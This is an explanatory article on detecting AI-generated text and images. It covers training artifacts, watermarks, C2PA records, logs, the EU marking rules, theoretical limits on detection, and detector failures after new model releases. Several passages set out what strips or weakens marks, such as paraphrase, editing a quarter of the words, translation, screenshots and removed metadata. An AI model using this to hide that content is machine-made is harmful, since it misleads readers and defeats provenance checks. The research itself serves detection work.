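Suppose, hypothetically, that raters choose an answer containing "delve" over an otherwise equal one 55% of the time. In the usual scoring model, that corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of using the word by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A word that used to appear in 1% of answers now appears in about 7% across all the chatbot's users, even though the raters preferred it only slightly and no one asked for more of it.

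Juzek and Ward tested this explanation in 2025, using Meta's Llama models. They looked for words that became more common after preference training, then imitated the rating step by asking people to choose between versions of a text. The participants systematically preferred versions that contained some of the overused words. This doesn't prove that every notorious habit arose this way. House style must matter too, since developers choose example answers and write instructions about tone.

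A developer can penalise the word "delve" to get rid of it, but the next round of ratings will reflect other slight preferences, and training will magnify those in the same way. The model's new habits are hard to predict, which is why Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, calls detection "a moving target".

Each artifact may be temporary even if generators always have some, just as a city can stay full although every resident eventually dies or moves away. Spero told Gizmodo that Pangram adds up hundreds of small, weak signals, whereas he looks for a few major red flags when he reads. A detector like Pangram can lose one signal, such as the em dash, without losing much accuracy. It is more vulnerable to a new model that changes many signals at once, and researchers can measure how much accuracy it then loses.

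Studies of writing style suggest that human and AI texts still differed at least until recently. In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, Mikros (2025) reviews work in which researchers compared how often human stories and AI imitations of them used common words, and found that the two fell into separate groups. In his own experiment, GPT-4o's imitations of a given author resembled one another but could still be distinguished from the author's real texts. Another team could tell computer code by GPT-4.1 from code by GPT-4o with more than 97% accuracy, so even closely related models differ in style.

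In a set of Japanese texts, however, writing from OpenAI's o1 was closer to human style than writing from the earlier GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, and even if newer models develop new habits, those habits may be harder to detect than the ones they replace. If generators imitated human writing perfectly, detectors would have nothing left to find, and mathematicians can state this limit exactly.

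### Marks that developers add on purpose

A developer that wants people to recognise its output can hide a watermark in the content, attach a signed record to the file, or keep a copy of what it generated. Unlike accidental artifacts, these methods are maintained deliberately, so the developer can keep using the same one when it replaces a model.

Text watermarks use the fact that a chatbot picks many of its words partly at random. In the simplest scheme, as Srinivasan describes it, the program favours certain words depending on what came before, and a detector that knows which words it favoured counts whether they are unusually frequent. That can make the prose slightly worse. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a way round the problem. A secret key, together with the last few words of the text, produces a number r between 0 and 1 for each word that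 might come next. If the model gives a word the probability p, the program picks the word with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

Anthropic uses the example sentence "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. If the key produces 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey", the values are about 0.31 and 0.57, so the program writes "grey". With different preceding words, the key would produce different numbers. Over many sentences, "overcast" still comes up 60% of the time, so a reader can't see the difference.

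Someone with the key can recalculate r for every word in a finished text and add up the values of −ln(1 − r). These values average 1 per word in unmarked text and more in marked text, because the program tended to pick words with a high r. A 200-word human passage should total about 200, give or take 14, and a total of 260 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

This is an advantage over perplexity. A person's plain writing may have low perplexity, but it is no more likely than other human writing to match the key's numbers, because they don't depend on style. The designer can work out the false positive rate mostly by arithmetic, without sampling every kind of human writer.

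The method fails where only one next word fits. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model will pick "Mathematica" whatever number the key produces. Anthropic therefore expects weaker marks in factual passages and code, and hardly any when Claude, its chatbot, only corrects someone's punctuation. Short texts also contain too few words for the detector to find the mark reliably.

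*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figures OpenAI published for its own watermarking scheme, textGrain. With the false positive rate set at 1%, OpenAI detected the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (around 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. Rates were substantially lower for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

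Pictures and sound have more room for a hidden pattern. Google's SynthID, which began with images, uses one trained model to embed a faint pattern in the pixels and another to find it. Srinivasan also describes a method for generators that start from random noise, in which the developer hides a pattern in the noise and the detector runs the generation backwards to recover it. Cropping or blurring doesn't easily remove this pattern, but the detector needs access to the generator.

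A signed provenance record, unlike a watermark, does not change the content itself. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. The developer's software adds a note to the file's metadata stating which tool made or edited the file. It then calculates a short code from the note and the file's contents and signs that code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the contents or the note. This makes the record hard to forge, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it, and uploading the file or changing its format can remove it. OpenAI therefore attaches both a record and a watermark to its images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the record holds more information, while the watermark is more likely to survive a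 screenshot.

The remaining method is a log, in which the provider stores everything its model generates, or a compact fingerprint of it, and searches the store when someone submits a suspicious item. The search can look for similar meaning instead of identical words. Krishna and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a store of 15 million generated texts and caught between 80% and 97% of paraphrased ones while flagging 1% of human texts. Logs therefore still work after rewording, the main weakness of text watermarks. But the provider has to keep what its users generated, often in private conversations, and let outsiders search it in some form.

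### Who marks what in 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has made marking, once experimental, a routine practice by requiring providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

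A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, the code generally calls for two layers of marking, in practice signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only in passages longer than 200 tokens. Logging is optional. The European Commission (2026) reports that the code had 266 signatories by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

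Google puts its watermark, SynthID, into most of the text, images, audio and video that its AI generates, according to Information Age. Anthropic marks the output of its supported models worldwide, using a version of Google's method for text and C2PA records for files. OpenAI marks images and audio everywhere, but announced in October that it would mark ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU. Rijo reports that customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models through the API can turn on the text watermark for some models in any country.

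Anyone can check an image for OpenAI's marks, but OpenAI gives its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations. Each detector finds only watermarks made with its own company's key. The code requires providers to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains that fact-checkers will then no longer have to try each detector in turn.

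### Why a missing mark proves nothing

All of these methods depend on the generator's developer, who has to build in the watermark, sign the file or keep the log, and then provide a way to check. No one can add a mark to text that older models have already produced, and a developer outside the scheme may not add one. Srinivasan points out that the developer no longer controls an open model, which anyone can download and run. A user can leave out the step that adds the watermark, and there is no central log.

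Marks can also be lost when the developer cooperates. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase, translation by something other than Claude, short passages and stripped metadata as reasons a mark may not be found. Some older Claude models may not mark text reliably if a programmer changes the settings that control randomness. When OpenAI's public tool finds no mark in an image, it reports no firm conclusion.

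Finding a watermark is much better evidence than not finding one, but it is evidence only that a model chose the words. If Claude translates a person's essay, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every word, even though the ideas and argument are the person's own. Readers can't use the watermark to distinguish that essay from one Claude wrote from scratch.

A university in Ohio that suspects a student of using ChatGPT would need OpenAI's approval to use the detector. Even if the university got approval and found no mark, it couldn't tell whether the student or ChatGPT wrote the text, because OpenAI doesn't mark ChatGPT's text by default outside the EU.

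## Whether perfect imitation makes detection impossible

Without a watermark to check, the university has to rely on a detector that looks for artifacts. Any such detector, present or future, can only be as accurate as the difference between the generator's writing and human writing allows. Statisticians measure this difference with total variation distance.

### Total variation distance

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, pictures two lotteries that hand out essays. The human lottery hands out essay x with probability H(x), and the AI lottery hands it out with probability A(x). A detector gets one essay and has to guess which lottery it came from. The total variation distance (TV) between the lotteries is

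TV = ½ × the sum of |A(x) − H(x)| over every possible essay x

TV is 0 if both lotteries give every essay the same probability, and 1 if no essay can come from both. Suppose, to keep the sums small, that only four essays exist:

| Essay | Probability from the human lottery | Probability from the AI lottery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
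| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The differences add up to 0.8, so TV is 0.4. A detector does best by flagging essays 3 and 4, which are more likely to come from AI than from a human. It then catches 70% of AI essays and falsely flags 30% of human ones. The gap between those rates is 40 percentage points, which equals the TV of 0.4.

This is no coincidence. If F is the set of essays that a detector flags, then

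detection rate − false positive rate = the sum of A(x) − H(x) over the essays in F

Adding an essay to F widens the gap only if AI is the likelier source, so the gap is widest when F contains all of those essays and no others. The probabilities in each lottery add up to 1, so AI's surplus on those essays equals its shortfall on the rest. The surplus is therefore half of the total difference, which is TV, and for every detector

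detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the same inequality from a lemma by the statistician Lucien Le Cam. The argument does not require the content to be text, so it applies equally to pictures and sound.

As Schnell points out, a detector that never made a mistake would need the total variation distance between human and generated text to be exactly 1, meaning a generator could never produce any text a person might write. This is impossible because a person and a generator could both write the same one-line thank-you note.

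### The impossibility argument

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the inequality into a limit on AUROC, the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. AUROC is also an area, which is where the name comes from (it stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). To draw the curve, move the threshold from its strictest setting to its laxest and plot the detection rate against the false positive rate at each step. Guessing gives a diagonal line with an area of ½ beneath it, and a perfect detector's curve has the whole square beneath it, an area of 1. Since the curve can't rise above the false positive rate plus TV, or above 1,

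AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

At a TV of 0.1, the best possible detector would be only slightly better than a coin toss. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if the TV is at least 0.89. Even a TV of 0.89 may not be enough, because the widest gap between the two rates may occur at a different threshold. A watermark avoids this limit by deliberately making AI text differ from human text for anyone with the key.

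To get from this arithmetic to the conclusion that detection will keep getting harder, Sadasivan and colleagues had to assume that the TV between generated and human writing shrinks as generators become more advanced. They called the assumption intuitive but acknowledged that it is very hard to check, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each.

Their first evidence came from a toy experiment on artificial sequences three symbols long, for which they could calculate TV exactly. Larger networks imitated the source more closely. They also compared text from four sizes of GPT-2 with ordinary web text, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups and replacing each word with its group's label. TV again fell as the models grew, but replacing words with five labels removes nearly everything a detector would use, so this second result is weak evidence about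 real prose.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further, describing convergence as "the intended goal of LLM training" and detection as a passing phase. There is a mathematical link between training and TV. A generator that learns to predict human text becomes less surprised by it, and its remaining surprise above the unavoidable minimum is a quantity D, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A result called Pinsker's inequality then guarantees that

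TV ≤ √(D/2)

If D shrinks to zero, TV does too. But D adds up over the words in a text. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.1, D must be no more than 0.02 for the whole text, or less than 0.00007 per word in a 300-word passage. The generator's perplexity on human writing would have to be within about 0.007% of the lowest that any predictor could achieve. A generator can predict text extremely well and still be far from that.

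### More text from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the impossibility argument assumes the detector is given only one text. A social media company that suspects an account is a bot can check hundreds of the account's posts.

Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human writing is 0.1 for a single passage. Then some feature, perhaps a complicated one, must appear in AI passages 10 percentage points more often than in human ones, say 60% of the time instead of 50%. Finding it in one passage is very weak evidence that AI wrote the passage. But in 600 independent passages from one account, a person would produce about 300 with the feature and a generator about 360. A detector that flagged every account with more than 330 would wrongly flag less than 1% of human accounts and miss less than 1% of AI accounts.

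For n independent passages, there is a general guarantee:

TV for n passages ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

With a TV of 0.1 per passage, the lower bound on the combined TV is about 0.4 at 100 passages and reaches 0.9 at 459. (A looser formula in Chakraborty and colleagues' proof gives 0.9 only at 600 passages.) The bound comes from measuring the overlap between the two sources as B, the sum of √(A(x)H(x)) over all passages x. B is at most √(1 − TV²). For independent passages the overlaps multiply, so n passages have an overlap of Bⁿ and a TV of at least 1 − Bⁿ. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) uses the same standard steps.

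Far fewer passages may be enough. If one AI passage in ten contains a phrase no person would ever write, and the rest are indistinguishable from human passages, TV is again 0.1. But a detector then only has to find that phrase, and the chance that it appears at least once passes 90% at 22 passages. Kontorovich (2024) proved in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* that a wide range of this kind is unavoidable for anyone who knows only the TV of each passage.

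None of this helps much with a single essay. An essay of 1,500 words contains only five passages of 300 words, and they aren't independent. They share a subject, a style and probably a prompt, so much of the evidence in the second passage repeats what was in the first. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent passages and found that a detector needs more of them than it would if they were independent.

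The calculation assumes that all the passages come from the same source. If a university pooled everything a student had handed in over three years, the collection would probably still look human even if the student had used ChatGPT for one essay out of forty. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in their survey of the field, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. A researcher who wants to estimate what share of 10,000 journal abstracts came from AI is in a much better position than a teacher with one essay, because the researcher doesn't have to be right about any particular abstract.

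### Are generators converging on human writing?

No one can calculate TV for real prose, but the inequality also works backwards. If a detector catches 95% of AI texts and falsely flags 5% of human ones, TV on that material must be at least 0.9. For a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, gives the rule as

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

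A good result therefore proves that the two sources are far apart, but they may also be far apart when the result is bad, because the detector may be poor.

AI-generated text may converge on human text because generators learn by predicting human text. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that the detector Pangram gave text from a base model, which has not been trained as a chatbot, a 98.8% probability of being human, compared with 17.1% for text from the chatbot version of the same model.

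Text can pass as human to Pangram and still be distinguishable from human writing. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on text from eight model variants, including a base model. The detector was least accurate on the base model's text, at 97.33%, and made no mistakes on some of the variants with further training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF* (2025) reports that preference training made a model's answers longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. The training that turns a text predictor into a popular product therefore seems to make its writing less like human writing.

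Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay wants a clear and correct one, without the mistakes an average person would make. Chakraborty and colleagues make a similar point about writing assistants, whose text can differ from most people's because it is better.

Training a generator to imitate a particular kind of writing can bring its output much closer to human text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), generators imitated named authors, and the detector Pangram flagged 97% of the imitations made by prompting alone but only 3% of those made after further training on the author's work. This doesn't show that the total variation distance (TV) between the imitations and human text was small, since a detector trained on such imitations might have caught them.

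*When Detection Fails* (2025) describes a better test, because the researchers gave their detectors unrealistically good conditions to find out how detectable the text could be. Tweets that the ordinary version of GPT-4o wrote on a given topic were almost completely detectable. After GPT-4o was trained further on real tweets, the best detector's accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points, to a little over 70%. On a balanced test, that accuracy implies only that the total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI tweets is at least about 0.4. This is good evidence that generators can approach human writing in very short texts. But if TV is 0.4 for one tweet, 27 independent tweets are enough to raise it to 0.9.

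People may also be starting to talk like chatbots. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tracked words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", in 360,445 academic talks and in podcasts, which came to about 740,000 hours according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Compared with an estimate of its frequency without ChatGPT, "delve" became more common after the chatbot's release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) is more cautious about the cause, since some of these words may already have been on the rise and nobody can observe a world without ChatGPT. Even if people are copying chatbots, a few words are a small part of what a trained detector uses, and developers may have removed them from newer models by the time people adopt them.

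The best evidence against convergence comes from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), which tested 23 model versions. Detectors trained on the same version that rewrote the abstracts caught a median of 99.9% of them at a 1% false positive rate, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of nearly 0.99. Ren and colleagues' near-perfect results with matched training data support the same conclusion, and they checked that differences in length were not responsible. These results leave open whether human and AI writing will converge in future.

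Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested general-purpose chatbots as detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and falsely flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. The total variation distance (TV) between these human and AI texts must therefore be close to 0.97 or higher.

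Another of their experiments bears on convergence more directly. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by different generators and asked which company's model had written each one. For texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, it named the right company 98% of the time. If two generators both wrote almost exactly like people, they would also write almost exactly like each other, because total variation distances obey the same rule as distances on a map:

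TV between two generators ≤ TV from the first to human writing + TV from the second to human writing

If the total variation distance (TV) between two generators' output is 0.9, at least one of them must be at a distance of 0.45 or more from human writing. Opus 5.5 did much worse with the other eight companies, naming the right one at most 35% of the time. It usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that some companies may have trained their models on the leading companies' output, in which case those models are becoming more like other models rather than more like people.

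These results don't account for how human writing may have changed. The human-written abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, for example, date from 2009 to 2018, so the experiment can't show whether the writing of people who have spent years reading chatbot prose is now harder to tell from a chatbot's.

### Whose writing counts as human?

Human writing comes from many sources, but the two lotteries represent it as one. Schnell's examples include a mathematician proving a lemma, a child taking an exam and a scientist writing in a second language. Ghosal and colleagues also consider a "monolithic" human distribution unrealistic.

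Individuals write differently enough for a machine to recognise them. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been made public. Given a single review, with no list of candidates and no web access, it correctly named the author 55% of the time.

A generator with one style therefore can't match everyone, since it can't be close to two people who write very differently from each other. But it can be close to one of them, and Garland works out what that means for the unlucky person. If a university insists that no student face a false positive rate above α, then

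detection rate ≤ α + TV between the AI's writing and that of the student closest to it

If the false positive rate is capped at 1% for every student (α) and the closest student's writing is at a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 from the AI's, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. In another of Garland's examples, 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of the AI, and the university uses a detector that catches 80% of AI essays. Each of those students faces a false positive rate of at least 75%, and a university that tests 10,000 human-written essays can expect about 750 false accusations. These figures are hypothetical, but the limit would apply even if generators stopped improving.

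A detector with a low average false positive rate could still repeatedly flag the same innocent writers. A rate of 0.01% might mean that every writer has a one in 10,000 chance of a false flag on each essay, or that one writer in 10,000 is falsely flagged every time.

It is unclear how many people write that much like a generator. Garland points to a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors falsely flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. But bad detectors could produce that result even if human and AI writing did not really overlap. Schnell recounts that when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, which suggests that the detectors were reacting mainly to plain wording. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from an American graduate admissions test. They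 separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and found no disadvantage for non-native speakers.

### Why the limit doesn't explain most failures so far

The theorem is sound. If a generator matched human writing exactly on some task, no detector could tell the two apart on that task, however much text it had. When the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text is small, every detector must do badly, even one trained on the texts in question.

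Most of the known failures don't involve perfect imitation. When a detector misses the output of a new generator, a detector trained on that output usually catches it, so the text must still contain artifacts that the old detector had not been trained to recognize. Many of the false accusations against non-native speakers in 2023 also seem to have come from detectors relying on how predictable the text was, which a better detector could avoid.

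The tweets from the retrained GPT-4o are the clearest exception, since even detectors trained for the purpose did badly on them. The mathematical limit may already matter when a text is that short and the generator was trained to imitate that kind of writing. For essays and articles, the more pressing problem is that detector developers can't train on a new generator's output until the generator exists, and by then people may already be using it.

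## What happens when a new model is released

Nakajima and Mizuno measured how much a detector misses during that gap. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018, a thousand from each of four broad fields, and had 23 model versions rewrite each one. Fourteen came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta, with release dates from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model first reduced the abstract to a list of key points and then wrote a new abstract from the list, so the new version kept the researchers' findings but used the model's wording.

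For each test, they trained a RoBERTa classifier on 3,164 of the original abstracts and the same number of rewrites, then tried it on 791 other papers. They first converted curly quotation marks, long dashes and subscripts into plain characters in every text. Publishers and databases had already done this to the human abstracts, so the classifier might otherwise have used curly quotation marks to tell the rewrites apart. They set the threshold at the score that flagged 1% of 5,000 human abstracts the detector had never seen.

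### Detectors that are one release behind

The detectors differed only in their training material, which represented four ways a journal might maintain its detector. The journal could retrain on output from the version it wants to catch, or on output from that version and the same company's earlier ones. It could train on only the earlier versions, which are usually all it has just after a release. Or it could train once, on the oldest version, and never update.

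Detectors trained on output from the version being tested scored a median of 99.9%, and those also trained on older versions scored a median of 99.3%. Detectors trained only on earlier versions still did well on 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor, with a median of 95.4% and a low of 85.5%.

The detectors missed most of the rewrites by the other two models. They caught 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a small open model that Meta released in August 2026. They caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model in the study.

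A big technical change in the generator did not reliably cause a drop in detection. Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 both had new internal designs, but a detector trained on Qwen3's predecessor still caught 94.7% of Qwen3's rewrites. The drop at GPT-5 was short-lived for anyone who retrained. Once the training data included GPT-5's rewrites, detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites by each later OpenAI version, without training on rewrites from any of those later versions.

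If a detector is never retrained, its age is a poor guide to whether it still works, because the results differ widely between companies' models. A detector trained to recognize only GPT-4, from 2023, caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. But one trained to recognize only Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later.

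Both breaks persisted under several changes to the experiment. A much simpler detector, based only on the words that occur in each sentence, caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Nakajima and Mizuno also tried two other rewriting prompts on a smaller sample and got similar results. When the threshold was lowered until 5% of human abstracts were flagged, detection rose to 57.9% for GPT-5 and 14.0% for Muse-Glimmer. A journal that did this would falsely flag five times as many authors and still miss most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

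### Why some releases break a detector

Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that vocabulary was behind the pattern. If two models favour the same words, a detector trained on one should recognise the other. To test this, they counted how often each word appeared in each version's rewrites and measured how far apart the counts were, using a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the word frequencies of two versions and M is the average of the two, then

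divergence = ½ × the sum of P log₂(P/M) + ½ × the sum of Q log₂(Q/M)

where both sums run over all the words. The result is 0 if the versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Imagine a language with only two words, "show" and "reveal". If one model uses "show" 80% of the time and the other uses it 20% of the time, the divergence is about 0.28.

Across all 253 pairs of versions, the larger the divergence between two versions, the worse a detector trained on one tended to do at detecting text from the other. The rank correlation between divergence and detection performance was −0.85, where −1 would mean that the pair with the largest divergence had the worst detection, the next largest had the next worst, and so on. It remained −0.80 after Nakajima and Mizuno allowed for the time between releases, the companies involved and the length of the rewrites. GPT-5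 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary was farthest from that of any earlier model by the same company.

This doesn't prove that vocabulary caused the failures, since a new model's sentence structure may differ along with its words. The divergence may still be a useful warning, because anyone with a sample of a new model's writing can calculate it soon after release and see whether existing detectors are likely to fail.

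A model's generation affected detection more than the company that made it. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model of about the same age. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI made both models.

Detectors trained on newer models also missed text from older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three newest versions in the study, all called GPT-5.6, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. In 47 of 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites. In 41 of the pairs, the detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older version's rewrites. A developer who replaces old training data with text from new models may end up with a detector that is useless for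 checking a thesis from 2023.

### Covering every version at once

A journal could try to avoid the problem by keeping every detector it has trained, running all 23 on each submission, and flagging the paper if any of them does. In Nakajima and Mizuno's simulation, this caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites. But each detector wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts, and together the 23 wrongly flagged 11.9%, or about one in eight. That is less than the roughly 21% (1 − 0.99²³) expected if their errors were independent, because the detectors often flagged the same human abstracts.

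The journal could instead pool the rewrites of all 23 versions and train one detector on them. It flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts and, for the median version, missed 2.8% of the rewrites. However, it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them.

Part of the reason could be that only about 138 of the 3,164 rewrites used to train the pooled detector were Muse-Glimmer's. Every detector in the experiment was trained on the same number of rewrites. But training the pooled detector on every available rewrite didn't help. It then missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites on average, ranging from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on which papers were in the training set. This may be because a single program struggles to learn 23 different styles while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of human writing.

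Nakajima and Mizuno also tried a compromise. They kept the 23 separate detectors but made them all stricter until the group as a whole flagged about 1% of human abstracts.

| Way of covering all 23 versions | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each flagging 1% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, together flagging about 1% | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 33.8% |

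The compromise catches Muse-Glimmer's text better than the pooled detector does, and it wrongly flags human authors at almost the same rate. But all three arrangements require the journal to have samples from the newest model already. Without them, even a varied training set may not help. A pooled detector trained on the 11 versions that the three companies had released before GPT-5 caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites, practically the same share as a detector trained only on OpenAI's earlier models.

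### How Pangram did on the same abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno also ran 5,000 of the human abstracts and 400 rewrites by each model through Pangram, the commercial detector. Pangram wrongly flagged one human abstract. Allowing for chance, its false positive rate on such abstracts is probably no higher than 0.11%. False positives may have been easy to avoid in this test, because developers train detectors on human writing from before 2022, and these abstracts had been public for years.

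Pangram missed many more rewrites than the purpose-built detectors did. Nakajima and Mizuno counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human-written, not if it labeled it "AI-assisted". Even so, Pangram missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the model. It did somewhat worse on newer models, but a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

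Muse-Glimmer was again the hardest model to detect. GPT-5 was the easiest for Pangram, although detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models had failed on it. Nakajima and Mizuno couldn't see Pangram's training data, but it may well have included text from GPT-5 or a similar model. So a new model may make one detector fail without affecting another.

The share of rewrites that Pangram missed also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. These results are for a version that Pangram retired on 30 September 2026.

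Four free detectors did far worse than Pangram. With the threshold again set to flag 1% of human abstracts, their median detection rates ranged from 0.1% to 4.3%. They did no better on GPT-4, the oldest model, than on many newer models, so new releases can't be the main reason for their poor results. None of the four had been trained on these abstracts. Researchers call any difference between the material a detector was trained on and the material it is later used on a distribution shift. Either a new kind of document or a new generator can cause one.

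### Other tests across model generations

Most updates within a model family are minor, and detectors usually still work well after them. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on successive versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For Binoculars, a widely used predictability method, the largest change in AUROC between versions of GPT-4o was about 0.03. The worst exception was a classifier OpenAI released in 2019, whose AUROC changed by up to 0.55 between versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The language models tested are old, but the overall result is consistent with the 18 releases on which Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors still worked well.

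General-purpose chatbots, which Desai and colleagues used as detectors, are not trained on text from a chosen list of generators, but the AI writing in their training data still depends on when their training ended. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write 1,000 texts each, then asked every model to judge all 15,000, along with 1,000 human texts.

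| Models acting as detectors | Missed text from 2023 and early 2024 models | Missed text from 2024–25 models | Missed text from 2026 models | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The oldest models labeled nearly all the text as human-written. The newest models did much better, but they missed about twice as much AI-generated text from their own generation as from earlier ones. This looks like evidence that AI writing is getting harder to detect.

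The averages combine very different results from individual detectors, however. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from about 89% on texts by the older models to 79% on texts by the 2026 ones, whereas GPT-5.5's stayed just under 99%. The newest texts therefore still contained enough clues for a strong detector to classify them accurately.

Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTrace*, found what looks like the opposite trend. They trained detectors to locate the AI-written passages in English and Russian texts that were partly written by humans. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of AI passages a detector finds with the share of its finds that are correct (1 is perfect). One detector's F1 rose by 0.11 for each year newer the generator was.

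The paper warns against concluding that newer models are easier to detect. The oldest generators in the test, such as LLaMA-7B and the Russian model ruGPT, were also small open models and rare in the training data, while the newer ones included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the training data covered well. Small models supplied only 32 of the 4,716 test texts, too few to say much about them. For a second detector, the trend was less than half as steep and could easily have been chance.

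LLMTrace suggests that a detector can often handle a new model if it was trained on enough similar ones. When Tolstykh and colleagues removed every DeepSeek, Mistral or Llama model from a classifier's training data, its F1 on a model from the missing family fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. Performance fell much more on another research group's test collection, which had different texts and generators. A classifier that had averaged about 98% accuracy on human and AI texts in its original test collection averaged 68% on the new one, while a classifier trained on the new collection reached 96%.

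### New image generators

Image detectors have also lost accuracy suddenly. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes earlier work in which their performance dropped significantly when generators moved to a very different architecture. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors for this problem. It orders 36 image generators by release date, then repeatedly trains a detector on the older ones and tests it on the next ones released.

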